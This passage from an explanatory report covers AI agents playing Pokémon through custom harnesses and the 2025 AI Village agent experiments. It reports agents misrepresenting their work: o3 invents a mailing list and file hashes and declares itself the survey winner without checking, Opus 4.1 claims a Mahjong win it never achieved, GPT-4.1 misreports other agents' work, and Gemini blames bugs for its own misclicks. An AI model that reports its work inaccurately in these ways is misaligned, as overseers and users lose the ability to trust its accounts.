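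Length cannot be the whole explanation, since the pathfinder could work well with more than 100,000 tokens. The pathfinder had one question to answer, while the playing model had a long record of its own actions, many of them unsuccessful. A language model tends to continue the patterns in its context, so a record full of failed attempts to go south makes the model more likely to try again. The harness limited this effect by replacing the record with a summary every 100 turns.

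Mazes made the repetition worse when the goal looked close. Google's researchers call this a topological trap, where the target seems easy to reach but the only route starts in another direction. In the Rocket Hideout, both an item and the correct staircase lay to the south, and the player could reach them only by going the long way round. Gemini could solve the same maze when the pathfinder planned the whole route at once. In Mt. Moon, Claude favored a nearby dead end over the correct route, which looks like the same failure.

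Gemini also pursued goals it could not achieve. In *Pokémon Blue*, a thirsty guard blocks the road until the player buys him a drink from a vending machine. In the game's 2004 remakes, he wants an item called Tea, which does not exist in *Pokémon Blue*. Gemini confused the two versions and spent many hours looking for the Tea or trying to hand it over.

Google's researchers call a severe case of this "context poisoning". A false goal could spread through the harness in this way:

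1. Gemini wrote the false goal into its list of goals.
2. The software put the list into the next prompt, where the goal looked like an established fact.
3. Gemini acted on the goal, and the next summary recorded those actions and the reason for them.
4. Guidance Gemini read the same goals and summaries, and could repeat the mistake in its advice.

By this stage, the false statement was in several parts of the prompt. Correcting one left the others in place, and recovery could take a very long time. Gemini sometimes repeated obviously pointless plans, such as walking in and out of a house to make a guard elsewhere move. It also adopted the blackout strategy, as Claude had in Mt. Moon with a different harness, so the behaviour was not limited to one model or notebook.

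Google's researchers name Guidance Gemini as one source of these fixations, although Zhang had added it partly to catch them. A critic given only the player's account of events has little basis for rejecting that account. The text map and game data could disprove a false belief about the character's position, but not a belief in an item that did not exist.

The instruction to play like a newcomer was meant to address errors such as the Tea. Gemini was to disregard what it knew about events, item locations and where Pokémon appear. Several hallucinations based on other versions of the game did not recur in the second run. The researchers think the instruction also hurt performance in a few important places, because much of what Gemini knew about the game was correct. Hershey had accepted a similar tradeoff when he told Claude not to trust its own knowledge.

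### What "agent panic" refers to

Google's researchers used the term "agent panic" for what happened when Gemini's team was low on health or power points (which limit how often a Pokémon can use its moves). Gemini's written reasoning repeated that it had to heal the team or escape from the cave immediately, and its play got worse. For whole stretches, it stopped using the pathfinder, although it needed a good route out more than anything else. This happened often enough that viewers in the Twitch chat learned to recognise it.

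The researchers put "panic" in quotation marks and wrote that the model simulated it. PC Gamer's *Google AI happens to be really bad at playing Pokémon* drew a closer comparison with human panic, opening with the sweaty palms of a player whose Pokémon is about to faint. People saw repetitive text and poorer decisions at about the same time, which could happen without any feeling of panic.

The same tendency that made Gemini repeat its actions may explain this. After several turns of text about the need to heal, more such text becomes likely, and instructions about tools may have less influence. A simpler possibility is that Gemini would have played badly at those points even with a healthy team, because a team usually runs low on health deep inside a cave, after a long stretch without a rest, when the route is difficult and the context is long.

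The researchers report observing the decline but did not measure it. An experiment could distinguish between the explanations by starting Gemini many times from one saved position, changing only the health figures in the text, and counting how often it used the pathfinder. Without such an experiment, "agent panic" is a useful name for a pattern in the stream, but the cause of that pattern is unknown.

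### The comparison with Claude

In April 2025, before Gemini had finished its first run, its lead over Claude looked decisive. After about 68,000 actions, Gemini was nearly twice as far through the game as Claude was after about 215,000. Claude had last made clear progress at about 118,000 actions, when it obtained the item for the move Flash, and had been stuck for almost three weeks since.

Logan Kilpatrick, who led the product team for Google AI Studio, announced that Gemini had its fifth badge while the next best model had three, "though with a different agent harness", as quoted in BusinessGhana's *Gemini has beaten Pokémon Blue*. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, joked that the company was working on "Artificial Pokémon Intelligence".

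Kilpatrick's qualification became the main point of dispute. *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?*, by the forum author who had criticised Claude's play in March, compared the two harnesses. Both offered similar kinds of help, but Gemini received more detailed labels and a text map, which the author considered a significant advantage.

The author thought Claude might have the better tool for finding routes, since its navigator reliably went where Claude pointed. One reader disagreed, pointing out that the navigator could reach only squares on the current screen, so Claude still had to work out how to get round a wall that extended beyond it. Gemini's pathfinder could plan a route halfway across a map if Gemini had already explored the ground. A maze that took Claude all day might take Gemini one or two turns on a return visit. The reader added that an agent that spends a day in a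 maze may also forget why it entered. The reader's argument seems stronger, given how much time Claude spent in places it had already visited.

Gemini's harness also changed during the comparison. Gemini received the pathfinder on 14 April, after it got stuck, while Hershey had made most of his improvements to Claude's harness before the stream began. When someone on Reddit asked why Gemini had been so much more successful, Zhang answered, "Better framework, in my opinion." He also asked people not to treat his stream as a benchmark.

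Luck also made comparison difficult. Gemini failed one trip through the Safari Zone because its bag had no room for the item it had come for. The author estimated that a rigorous comparison would need at least ten full playthroughs, which might take a year, and by then there would be new models.

Some readers thought this missed the point. One said that nobody had claimed the streams were a rigorous test, and asked why getting so far with fairly light support was not a success. The objection to the post is reasonable, since Kilpatrick had mentioned the harness himself. Gemini's progress showed that a general-purpose language model could handle the middle of the game once software did most of the seeing and mapping. It did not show that Gemini would have beaten Claude if they had swapped harnesses, and the like-for-like tests in *Research Notes* found only modest differences between them.

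### o3 and GPT-5 on *Pokémon Red*

OpenAI's models played on a third stream, GPT Plays Pokémon, beginning with o3. *Livestream*, an announcement on OpenAI's community forum, invited people to watch o3 plan its moves, explain its reasoning, analyse the map visually and save information to memory. One viewer replied that o3 had spent the last five minutes moving back and forth over the same six squares.

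o3 finished *Pokémon Red* in 18,184 steps. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, took 6,470, according to TechRadar's *GPT-5 just completed Pokémon Red in a new world-record time*. TechRadar presents the figure as the number of steps the character took, but that cannot be right, since skilled players need more button presses than that just to reach the second gym. The steps must be turns of the agent's loop, many of them with a long series of presses.

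The length of the run supports this reading. TweakTown's *ChatGPT-5 just beat Pokémon Red in record time for an AI* reports that GPT-5 took just under a week, which is about 90 seconds a step, compared with 14 seconds for Claude on its first stream. Gemini's second run took almost six times as many steps as GPT-5's and about two and a half times as many hours. The difference in steps depends heavily on how much each harness lets a model do in one turn.

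The comparison between o3 and GPT-5 is more informative because both played the same game on the same stream. GPT-5 needed 36% as many steps, which TweakTown attributes to fewer hallucinations, better spatial skills and better planning. Those reasons are plausible, but Zhang's two runs show how much a stream's harness can change between attempts, and we can't tell the causes apart from one run of each model.

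### *Pokémon Crystal*

By late 2025, developers had moved on to *Pokémon Crystal*, a longer and more complex sequel. The player collects eight badges in a new region, defeats the Elite Four and the Champion, then travels to the region of the original game for eight more. The last and strongest opponent is Red, the hero of the first game. Completing the game can mean defeating either the Champion or Red, so a step count also depends on where the developer stopped counting.

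GPT-5 finished *Crystal* in 9,517 steps and 202 hours, according to *GPT-5 Conquers Pokémon Crystal & Google Translate Gets Gemini-Powered Upgrade*, a news roundup on a blogging site. GPT-5.1 took 9,454 steps and 108 hours. Its harness was fairly light, though a good minimap and carefully developed prompts were still important. Gemini 3 Pro, playing in Zhang's harness, defeated Red after 24,178 turns, by AIgazine's count.

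The table brings together the completions from 2025. The last column divides the hours by the number of turns, and it is approximate.

| Model | Game | Turns of the loop | Hours | Seconds per turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, first run | *Blue* | about 106,500 | 813 | 27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, second run | *Blue* | 36,801 | 406.5 | 40 |
| o3 | *Red* | 18,184 | – | – |
| GPT-5 | *Red* | 6,470 | just under 168 | about 90 |
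| GPT-5 | *Crystal* | 9,517 | 202 | 76 |
| GPT-5.1 | *Crystal* | 9,454 | 108 | 41 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | *Crystal* | 24,178 | about 424 | 63 |

GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 took almost the same number of turns to finish *Crystal*, but GPT-5.1 needed about half the time. Neither turns nor time directly measures how well a model plays.

In late 2025, Zhang raced Gemini 3 Pro against Gemini 2.5 Pro in *Crystal*, as he explains in *Gemini 3 Pro vs 2.5 Pro in Pokemon Crystal*. When Gemini 3 Pro had all 16 badges and had defeated Red, Gemini 2.5 Pro had four badges, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Google AI Agent Achieves Pokémon Victory with “Operation Zombie Phoenix”*. The title refers to the plan Gemini 3 Pro devised for the seven-hour final battle.

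Quantum Zeitgeist describes the newer model as at least twice as fast as the older one, and perhaps eight times as fast. AIgazine reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro also finished, after about 42,108 turns. That could be true only if the older model kept playing long after the race or the figure comes from another run.

Although each model had only one run, this race is better evidence about the models than the April comparison was. The twelve-badge gap is far larger than the differences between Claude's early attempts. Zhang had also developed his harness while watching Gemini 2.5 Pro, so any bias in its design probably favoured the older model. The hours also understate Gemini 3 Pro's advantage. In alphabetting's discussion thread *Gemini 3 Pro vs. 2.5 Pro in Pokemon Crystal*, one reader quotes Zhang as explaining that the new model was often overloaded, which caused long interruptions that the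 older model mostly avoided.

Gemini 3 Pro's run almost certainly cost less than the $22,560 estimated by another reader in the thread, who priced all 1.88 billion tokens as output. That averages about 78,000 tokens a turn, far more than a model would normally write before pressing a few buttons. Most of the tokens must have been input, which is cheaper, because the software sends the notes, map and recent history again at every turn.

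The developers of the three main streams each had free access to only one company's models. Because of the prices, nobody in 2025 ran Claude, Gemini and GPT through a whole game with the same harness. Harnesses later became lighter. In 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol finished another Pokémon game, *FireRed*, on GPT Plays Pokémon with a harness that gave it only the screen image, according to OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*.

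## The AI Village with human helpers, April to June 2025

In April 2025, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet was trying to get through Mt. Moon on Twitch, another copy was raising money for charity in the AI Village. The Village was the idea of Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI advances very quickly. He pitched it to AI Digest in August 2024 with a month-by-month story of what the agents might do. *Season 1 Recap*, by AI Digest's Shoshannah Tekofsky, describes the original plan as 100 agents, each with its own computer and goal, all streamed. AI Digest started with four agents and one shared goal.

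### The case for the Village and the objections

Kokotajlo donated $100,000 to the Village in June 2025. He called it a qualitative benchmark, meaning that people could watch what agents were able and inclined to do instead of reading a score. He compared it to the pictures that successive versions of the image generator Midjourney made from one prompt, which show more about progress than the company's revenue or test results. He guessed that AI safety funders should be spending about $4 million a year on the Village.

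Some readers of his appeal thought the Village would mainly add to the hype around AI. One argued that companies already compete to produce flashy demonstrations, and that if the aim was to win support for slowing AI down, the money should go directly to people campaigning for that. Another feared that a repeatable test of open-ended work would give companies a new target to train their models towards. A third worried instead that people who saw an agent get lost in Google Docs might decide that agents are rubbish and stop paying attention.

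Kokotajlo thought that AI companies had plenty of hype already, and that it mattered more for the public to know what agents could do. He worried about helping the companies' researchers, but pointed out that the same complaint applies to any organisation that measures AI capabilities, such as METR. Adam Binksmith, who founded AI Digest, answered that the Village was not an advocacy project. He wanted to help people form their own view of current AI, including people who would never pay for an agent or know what to ask it.

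The hype objection looks weak because AI Digest published long descriptions of the agents' failures. The objection about training is harder to dismiss, although a single run with strangers giving advice would have made a poor training target. That objection applies more to the larger Village that Kokotajlo wanted. Much of the case for the Village depends on whether watching the agents changed viewers' opinions, which nobody measured.

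### Four computers and a chat room

Each agent had a Linux computer that AI Digest rented from a cloud company. Binksmith explains in The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Village*, a podcast interview from soon after the second goal ended, that the software was a modified version of a demonstration from Anthropic. The Claude models were good at locating buttons on the screen. The other models often missed, so AI Digest gave them an extra function that returned a button's coordinates. All the agents could also run typed commands and receive the results as text, but they rarely did.

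The agents had Google accounts and could browse the internet and send email. They had no money and could not speak on the phone. The organisers withheld the Google passwords because an agent would probably have shown them on the stream, so any agent that got logged out had to ask for help.

The Village ran for two hours each weekday. Binksmith said the four models together cost about $3,000 a month, which works out to roughly $70 an hour.

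Any visitor to the website could write in the chat alongside the agents. The organisers' messages looked like any visitor's, but the agents remembered which people could fix things for them. Claude Opus 4, which joined in May, kept a list of which visitors were helpful and which it should not trust.

AI Digest set each goal in a chat message and, unlike now, did not repeat it in the standing instructions, so the agents had to keep the goal in their own notes. They stuck to it for the full 30 days both times. The notes worked much like the current ones, except that an agent could add a line after each chat message or computer session, whereas now it can do so after every 40 actions. When an agent rewrote notes that had grown too long, it could correct or drop anything it had come to believe was false.

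Binksmith said the organisers kept this simple because a design that suited GPT-4o might hold back a later model. He had expected the agents to write down their own weaknesses and plan around them, but he saw little of that.

Each agent could read only its own notes and see only its own screen. It relied mainly on the chat to learn what the others were doing, so a claim one agent made there could end up in four sets of notes. Tekofsky reports that the agents believed for weeks that they all shared one computer, until they discovered on day 35 that each had its own.

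### Nearly $2,000 for charity

The first goal was to choose a charity and raise as much money for it as possible. The agents chose Helen Keller International, partly because of cost-effectiveness estimates from the charity evaluator GiveWell, and set up a page on the donation site JustGiving. They later added Malaria Consortium for European donors who could not give to an American charity, according to an AI Digest timeline. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the timeline's text, and AI Digest warns that it may contain mistakes.

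Binksmith wrote in *Introducing the AI Village* that the agents had raised $300 after a week. In mid-April, o1's notes, published by AI Digest, put the total at $400. By the end, after 38 days, the agents had raised $1,984, of which $1,481 went to Helen Keller International and $503 to Malaria Consortium. About four-fifths of the money therefore came in after mid-April.

AI Digest replaced three of the four starting agents along the way:

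| Agent | Days in the Village | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | All 30 | Set up the first donation page and a Twitter account, posted regularly, answered questions from the public and sent out a press release |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Until day 23 | Tried much the same things with less success, and failed to set up a donation page |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | From day 23 | Got round a recurring file-sharing problem by sending the others a banner through LimeWire |
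| GPT-4o | Until day 12 | Repeatedly paused itself, once for 12 hours |
| GPT-4.1 | From day 12 | Wrote many documents that nobody used, and incorrect reports on what other agents had done |
| o1 | Until day 13 | Commented on Reddit to earn the standing to post there, until Reddit suspended it as a bot |
| o3 | From day 13 | Made images for the campaign |

Claude 3.7 raised most of the money. Its best-received posts were a parody in which executives at a mosquito company panicked about donations to fight malaria.

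The agents lost a lot of time to ordinary software. Several of them typed an email's subject into the recipient field. They set Google Drive files to be open to anyone with the link, but their teammates still got an error page. Claude 3.7 drafted a thank-you email to donors but made up the recipient's address, and a person had to explain that debugging would not make the address work.

The agents also wrote far too many planning documents. Binksmith suggested that they use the chat instead, since everyone could read it. They agreed to ban Google Docs, but then began writing documents in LibreOffice on their own computers, where the others could not open them.

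Viewers helped and hindered the agents throughout. One suggested making the Twitter profile picture with ChatGPT, and according to o1's notes, another offered to match donations up to $60. Others asked the agents to play Wordle, build a video game, watch cat videos or write maths exercises in Spanish. Some encouraged the agents to open an OnlyFans page, and AI Digest introduced chat moderation earlier than it had planned.

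### A story in Dolores Park

AI Digest let the agents choose their second goal, and they wanted to write an interactive story together. According to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, the organisers hinted that this was not very challenging, so the agents added a suggestion from Twitter and proposed to celebrate the story with 100 people in person.

GPT-4.1 quickly wrote all of "Resonance" in the chat. The science fiction story was about a city that secretly harvests energy from its citizens, and the audience would vote at three points on what happened next. Claude 3.7 turned the story into slides. AI Digest then replaced GPT-4.1 with o4-mini, which stated the story's length without having opened it. A few days later, Claude Opus 4 replaced o4-mini and worked with Claude 3.7, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro for the rest of the goal.

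Finding a venue was much harder. The agents chose San Francisco, a sensible choice for such an event, but o3 invented a budget and they began by considering expensive places. Over 26 days, they sent eight emails to venues: one from o3, three from Claude 3.7 and four from Opus. Claude 3.7 began negotiating with one venue before learning that it cost $7,500. A free library room closed at 5:30 pm, but the event was due to start at 7 pm. When the library did not answer their emails, the agents decided to phone. None of them could make calls, although o3 insisted that it could.

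Around 10 June, eight days before the event, Binksmith told the agents to stop looking and pick a park. o3 chose Dolores Park. The agents' sign-up forms had not worked for the public. o3 also kept sharing incomplete links to them until viewers taught the agents to paste a link instead of typing it from memory. Two days before the event, Opus checked the form and found that eight people had signed up.

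AI Digest arranged for someone to film the event but left the agents to find a host. Opus emailed two people who had signed up, and both agreed. Meanwhile, Claude 3.7 advertised for a host on Twitter, and Larissa Schiavo volunteered the day before the event. She worked with Eleos AI Research, which studies whether AI systems could be conscious or deserve rights.

Claude 3.7 replied to Schiavo within 15 minutes with the time, the place and a description of what she would have to do. Schiavo recalls in *PRIMARY HOPE* that she did not write back at once, and that 17 minutes later the agents were considering an urgent follow-up. She then sent three emails, not realising that the agents had gone offline until the next day. The slides reached her at 6:08 pm on 18 June, less than an hour before she was due to start reading.

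AI Digest counted 23 people in the park. At the first vote, the slide for the option the audience had chosen made no sense. Schiavo reported this in the chat, the agents edited the slides, and the reading continued. Afterwards, the agents tried to order her a cheese pizza, but they had no credit card. While they were trying, a stranger from a running group happened to offer the audience some leftover cheese pizzas.

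### The 93-person contact list

The event's most expensive mistake began with a message from o3. Claude 3.7 had made a sign-up form and started promoting the event when o3 mentioned a mailing list of 93 people, which did not exist. The claim then spread:

1. o3 told Claude 3.7 to look up the list.
2. Claude 3.7 took this as an instruction to create a file. It made an empty one and named it "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93".
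3. All the agents recorded the list in their memory notes.
4. In later sessions, they read those notes and searched for the list again, which gave them more to discuss in the chat and more to write down.

The agents searched for four days and kept looking even after several visitors told them the list had never existed. o3 even reported hashes (codes computed from a file's contents) for the missing files. Opus tried to rebuild the list from its mailbox and produced the addresses of the agents and the help desk. Claude 3.7 did much the same and added three venues.

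On about 13 June, Binksmith wrote in the chat that one agent had hallucinated the claim and the others had recorded it. His message refers to lost responses to the sign-up form, so the claim may by then have changed from a missing list to missing responses. AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*, another summary by Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates the search to day 63, or about 3 June, a week before the agents settled on a park. *Season 2 Recap* places the search after they chose the park, which fits better with a four-day search that ended around the time of Binksmith's message.

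Tekofsky writes in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* that every agent spent more than eight hours looking for the list, which o3 had made up. That is about four days at two hours a day, and roughly a sixth of the 48 or so hours the Village ran on this goal.

Tekofsky's explanation is "sycophantic agreement", a tendency to go along with whatever others assert. o3 had also appointed itself operations lead and often gave instructions. AI Digest's *o3*, a profile covering the model's whole stay, reports that the other agents agreed to 96% of its 192 requests and followed through on 71%. But o3 also agreed to all 51 requests the others made of it. The agents seem to have agreed with almost anyone, so o3's title probably mattered less than how often it told the others what to do.

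The list's existence was also unusually hard to disprove. For weeks, the agents had been unable to open files that did exist, so failing to find this one was weak evidence against it. The empty file with "93" in its name looked like a trace of the list. Once the claim was in an agent's own notes, it could look like something the agent had seen. The agents also had reason to distrust the people denying it, because some visitors to the chat regularly tried to trick them. No one has tested how much each of these factors mattered.

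After the event, the agents surveyed attendees about who should lead the Village. o3 made another false claim when it announced, without looking at the responses, that it had won. Claude 3.7 was able to check this claim against the responses and found that attendees preferred a rotating leadership.

Gemini's false goals in *Pokémon Blue* had spread in a similar way, but only between copies of one model, whereas the false statement in the Village spread between models from three companies. Using different models did not stop the error from spreading, because none of them had independent evidence about the list.

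Other messages between the agents had less effect. Gemini made some good illustrations for the story and emailed one to all the other agents, who ignored it. It then seems to have forgotten about the pictures, and the organisers found them on its computer after the event. AI Digest did not know why the agents took up the list but not the pictures. One possible reason is that o3 had attached a task to the list, while Gemini left the recipients to decide what to do with the picture.

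### How much the agents did themselves

AI Digest calls the gathering the first event organised by AI. The agents wrote the story, publicised the date, found a host and repaired the slides while the audience waited. They also kept working towards one event for a month, which is impressive for these models, although they sent only eight emails to venues in nearly four weeks. But they needed Binksmith to end their venue search, and he has since written that this generation of agents needed hand-holding to make progress.

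Accepting help does not by itself make an agent less capable. People who organise events often ask for favours, and Binksmith argued that agents would show they understood their situation if they worked out for themselves that they should ask sympathetic people. By that standard, the agents deserve credit for finding Schiavo, because they knew they needed a host and advertised for one. They deserve less credit for choosing a park, pasting links correctly or giving up on the list, because people pointed out those problems to them, many times in the case of the list.

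The totals are a poor measure of the agents' skill because they depended heavily on who was watching. Tekofsky says in *More capable AI, less money raised* that donations in 2025 came mainly from people following the agents' progress, and that a repeat in 2026 with much more capable agents raised only $510. The 2025 campaign also raised less than the models cost to run, though the organisers had set it up to test the agents, not to raise money efficiently.

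Attendance had the same limitation. Schiavo writes that she already knew most of the people in the park, including her fiancé and one of her bosses at Eleos. She had volunteered largely out of curiosity and suspected that many people would have ignored the request as spam. AI Digest says that when it set a similar goal in June 2026, it gave the agents a week of Schiavo's time and $1,000 from the start.

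Some people close to the project thought this kind of support defeated its purpose. Lighthaven, a venue with ties to the AI safety community, turned down the agents' request partly because holding the event there would have felt less genuine than using an ordinary venue. Ordinary venues were a better test of whether the agents could persuade people with no interest in the experiment, and the agents didn't manage to book any of them.

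## The AI Village without human helpers, mid-2025 to December 2025

The Village's third goal began on 26 June 2025, eight days after the reading in Dolores Park. Binksmith asked each of the four agents (Claude Opus 4, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) to open its own merchandise store, and said the most profitable store would win. They had nearly three weeks, no advertising budget, and access to print-on-demand services, which print a T-shirt only after someone orders it.

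At first, viewers could still write in the chat, and some invented market news. AI Digest's *Create your own merch store*, a summary by Claude Sonnet 4.5, reports their claims that squirrel merchandise was up 225% and that a presidential decree had subsidised Japanese bears. Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped a planned flower design and drew a bear, as it recalls in *I’m Gemini. I sold T-shirts. It was weirder than I expected*. Other viewers helped. After Opus had spent more than 75 minutes on a "Create store" button that did nothing, one pointed out that its store name was too long.

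Partway through the contest, AI Digest closed the chat to viewers to see which strategies the agents would choose without advice and how well they would carry them out. It reopened the chat for the holiday after the contest but kept viewers out during the goals that followed. Staff still solved CAPTCHAs (puzzles that websites use to keep out automated visitors), stepped in when agents gave up, and later let agents ask for a human volunteer.

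Binksmith took the final results from the agents' accounts with the printing service, as AI Digest's *Holiday* (2025) records:

| Agent | Profit | Revenue | Orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | $126 | $564 | 24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | $68 | $198 | 8 |
| o3 | $39 | $111 | 8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $22 | $106 | 4 |

That is $255 of profit on $979 of revenue. Tekofsky's review of the year gives a round figure of $200 in sales, which matches neither total.

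Opus won mainly by publishing more than 25 promotional articles on Telegraph, which does not require an email address. Some advertised a mystery discount of 38.5%, until o3 went through Opus's checkout and reported in an article of its own that there was no such discount. Neither agent knew how its own store was doing. Opus thought it had about 40 orders, and o3 thought it had none.

As with the charity campaign, much of the money came from viewers of the Village, so the ranking is weak evidence of skill at selling. Most of the T-shirts came in only one size because the agents hadn't realised they had to click on each size separately, and one viewer bought an extra-small shirt that was too small to wear.

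### How Gemini came to believe it was trapped

Gemini came last largely because it kept clicking in the wrong place. It misused the function that returned a button's coordinates, so a "Publish" button would do nothing, or a drawing program would open for no obvious reason. Gemini recorded these events in its memory notes as software faults, so when it next missed a button, another fault seemed the most likely explanation.

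The list grew to include the printing service, Gemini's home folder, its terminal, its browser and its email. In their notes to Gemini's account, the editors attribute most of these problems to misclicks and wrongly completed fields, but they confirm that the software connecting Gemini to its terminal had a fault at one point. Being right at least once probably made Gemini's other entries harder to doubt.

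On day 99 of the Village, 9 July, Gemini emailed the help desk and overlooked the reply. It then published an article on Telegraph called "A Desperate Message from a Trapped AI: My Plea for Help". The next day, a staff member named Zak told Gemini that its computer was working and that it was clicking on the wrong things. He and Larissa Schiavo, who had hosted the reading in the park, talked with the agent, and the computer was fully restarted. Gemini had its bear T-shirt on sale with five days left. The restart, the explanation and the encouragement came at about the same time, so it is impossible to tell which helped.

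In its own account after the contest, Gemini still blamed a series of bugs and claimed that it had only a day left after the rescue. The editors point out that its store had opened 13 days before the end. In its summary for the timeline, Claude Sonnet 4.5 states that Gemini never listed a product, although the accounts show four orders. Many details of the Village's daily life in 2025 come from summaries of this kind, which can repeat an agent's false beliefs.

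The correction did not last either. A day after the contest ended, Gemini emailed the help desk about another critical problem. A viewer worked out that the button to continue did not work because Gemini had been trying to price shirts below what the printing service charged to make them.

The organisers told Gemini to assume by default that an error was its own. According to Binksmith, in *Claude Plays... Whatever it Wants*, this improved its performance while the instruction stayed at the top of its notes. By late August, after many rewrites, the instruction had lost its meaning and Gemini was finding bugs everywhere again. The organisers had given the instruction only once, but every misclick gave Gemini another reason to record a bug, so its notes were bound to drift back unless someone repeated the correction. AI Village's *Saving Gemini* describes a more severe relapse in 2026.

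### A week of games

By August, the Village had seven agents and ran for three hours a day. GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.1 joined on 18 August, the day a new contest began. The agents had five days to complete as many games of their choice as they could. Binksmith advised them at the start to avoid games that needed quick reactions, because they could act only once every few seconds.

The agents won no games. GPT-5 settled on Minesweeper after a minute and played it all week. Binksmith judged its moves about as good as random ones, and summaries of its reasoning suggested that it was misreading the board. GPT-5 also spent a day and a half making a score sheet and trying to share it.

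The same model had finished *Pokémon Red* in under a week on GPT Plays Pokémon. Minesweeper is a much smaller game, but the player must read every square correctly, and the Village's general harness provided only a screenshot. Tekofsky lists this among the Village's limitations.

The other agents failed in different ways:

- Grok 4 had trouble writing its instructions in the format the software required, so it often could not click or type.
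- Claude Opus 4.1 announced that it had won at Mahjong Solitaire, but it had not matched a single pair of tiles.
- Claude Opus 4 reached a score of 3,036 in the number puzzle 2048, and solved one of six word puzzles in a game called Hurdle. Binksmith thought that puzzle was probably the best play of the week.
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried four other games, then followed Opus 4 to 2048 and scored 3,076.
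- Gemini tried more than 19 games and declared most of them broken. It made some progress in Progress Knight, where the player earns money largely by waiting.

o3 played one session of 2048, after a reminder from the organisers, and spent the rest of the week looking for a spreadsheet. It believed it had made an "environment matrix" during the previous holiday, when the agents had worked on collecting environmental data. Binksmith thinks the spreadsheet probably never existed. o3 had written the new goal into its notes without removing the old tasks, so it kept treating them as current. Binksmith's kickoff message had specifically told the agents that the environmental project was over and that they should update their notes.

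AI Digest's *Complete as many games as you can in a week!* (2025), another summary by Claude Sonnet 4.5, names Opus 4.1 as the likely winner and counts the mahjong game as completed. It also credits Opus 4 with finishing Minesweeper, although Binksmith found that Opus had flagged only four of the ten mines. AI Digest's *Beat the hardest game you can!* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had beaten twelve games without code or solvers by June 2026.

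### An experiment with nothing to compare

On 8 September, the agents were given two weeks to design, run and write up an experiment on people. They decided to study how much people trust an AI's recommendations and whether the AI's personality affects that trust.

AI Digest's *Design, run and write up a human subjects experiment* describes an ambitious plan that varied three features of the AI, with three, three and two settings. This gave 18 conditions, and with five scenarios for each, the agents needed 90 different texts. They calculated that they would need 126 participants, seven per condition. The plan also involved payments to participants and, in Claude 3.7's version, rooms and time slots.

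The agents could do none of this because they had no money or bodies. After four days, Zak told them to stop documenting bugs and run something they could carry out. The organisers also asked them to reconsider the design because it promised participants money, confidentiality and ethics approval that the agents could not provide.

Tekofsky explains in *Research Robots* that two agents then did most of the work. Opus 4.1 wrote the survey and analysed the answers, and Claude 3.7 recruited people by email and Twitter, though most of the email addresses were invented. The organisers had reminded the agents that they could use Twitter, email and human helpers, and these were the most effective methods. The organisers also paid to upgrade the survey account, which had a limit of ten responses.

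The agents recruited 39 people, but the survey never assigned anyone to a condition. Everyone answered the same questions, so there was no control group and nothing to compare. Opus 4.1 discovered this when it exported the data. The agents had meant to assign people randomly by the last digit of their birth year, which the survey asked for. That would not have worked as planned, because a digit has only ten possible values and the design had 18 conditions.

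Tekofsky concludes that the agents could design a good experiment but then ran a poor version of it. She thinks they lacked a sense of what an agent in their position could do. The missing experimental conditions look like a more ordinary failure of memory. When the agents cut the plan down to fit their means, they dropped the conditions but kept a survey question whose only purpose was to assign people to them.

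### From debates to blogs

The Village worked through 16 goals between April and December 2025. Several of the shorter ones produced little that anyone could measure. The dates and most of the results below come from the timeline that AI Digest publishes:

| Start | Goal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 18 July | Design a test of open-ended work and take it | Two weeks of documentation before staff told the agents to begin testing themselves |
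| 1 September | Debate in two teams | o3 won, and agents forfeited some speeches because of confusion over timing |
| 22 September | Take personality tests | The two Claude agents got very similar profiles |
| 29 September | Give each other therapy | Agents coached one another out of repetitive loops |
| 6 October | Choose your own goal | Generative art, news digests and a bot that used NASA data |
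| 13 October | Build a personal website | Five agents published their own, and Claude 3.7 built Grok 4's |
| 3 November | Create a popular daily puzzle game | A copy of the word game Connections, after long struggles to put it online |
| Late December | Carry out acts of kindness | Technical support and thank-you emails, some of which the recipients regarded as spam |

After the complaints about the thank-you emails, the organisers told the agents not to send people unsolicited messages.

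On 20 October, the agents began work on the goal of reducing global poverty as much as possible. In three days, they built a working benefits screener, a website where people could check what support they might be able to claim. They then tried to publicise it, but Reddit blocked them and more than 50 emails to charities brought no replies. Some of the Claude agents' outreach contained fabricated claims. The agents spent the last day trying to correct a two-space indentation error in a configuration file. There is no sign that the screener reduced anyone's poverty.

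On 17 November, each agent began a blog on the publishing site Substack. Seven agents had published a first post by the evening, according to AI Digest. The most popular blog belonged to Claude Opus 4.5, which joined the Village about a week later. The blog gained 98 subscribers in a week and had 106 when Tekofsky's review appeared in February 2026. Almost all of its subscribers had therefore joined while the goal was running and Village viewers were watching. The agents later published their predictions about the future of AI for these readers.

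### Chess by program

The chess tournament in mid-December was the last large contest of the year. The agents played one another on Lichess, a free chess site, and most of them struggled to move a piece. Opus 4.5 failed to make a move in 28 consecutive sessions of clicking, according to AI Digest's *Compete against each other in an online chess tournament*.

It then switched to the site's API, which lets programs send moves as text. Within hours, nearly all the other agents did the same. Opus 4.5 had made eight moves by clicking and finished with 91. The summary contradicts itself about where the idea came from. It credits several agents with discovering the API independently, but later describes them as succeeding immediately after a person suggested it.

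DeepSeek-V3.2, the first agent in the Village that could not see images, wrote a program that checked every 30 seconds for an opponent's move. The summary calls this a real achievement. But the organisers found that only agents using Stockfish, a chess engine far stronger than any person, delivered checkmate in the tournament. Those agents included DeepSeek, which Tekofsky names as the winner. Its result is good evidence that it could connect one program to another, but almost none of how well it could play.

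Two agents barely took part. GPT-5 spent the whole week trying to log in and never played. Gemini 2.5 Pro reported game-breaking bugs on the last day. Staff told it to do its best with workarounds, but it withdrew from the tournament and took on the role of historian of the site's collapse.

### What spread through the chat

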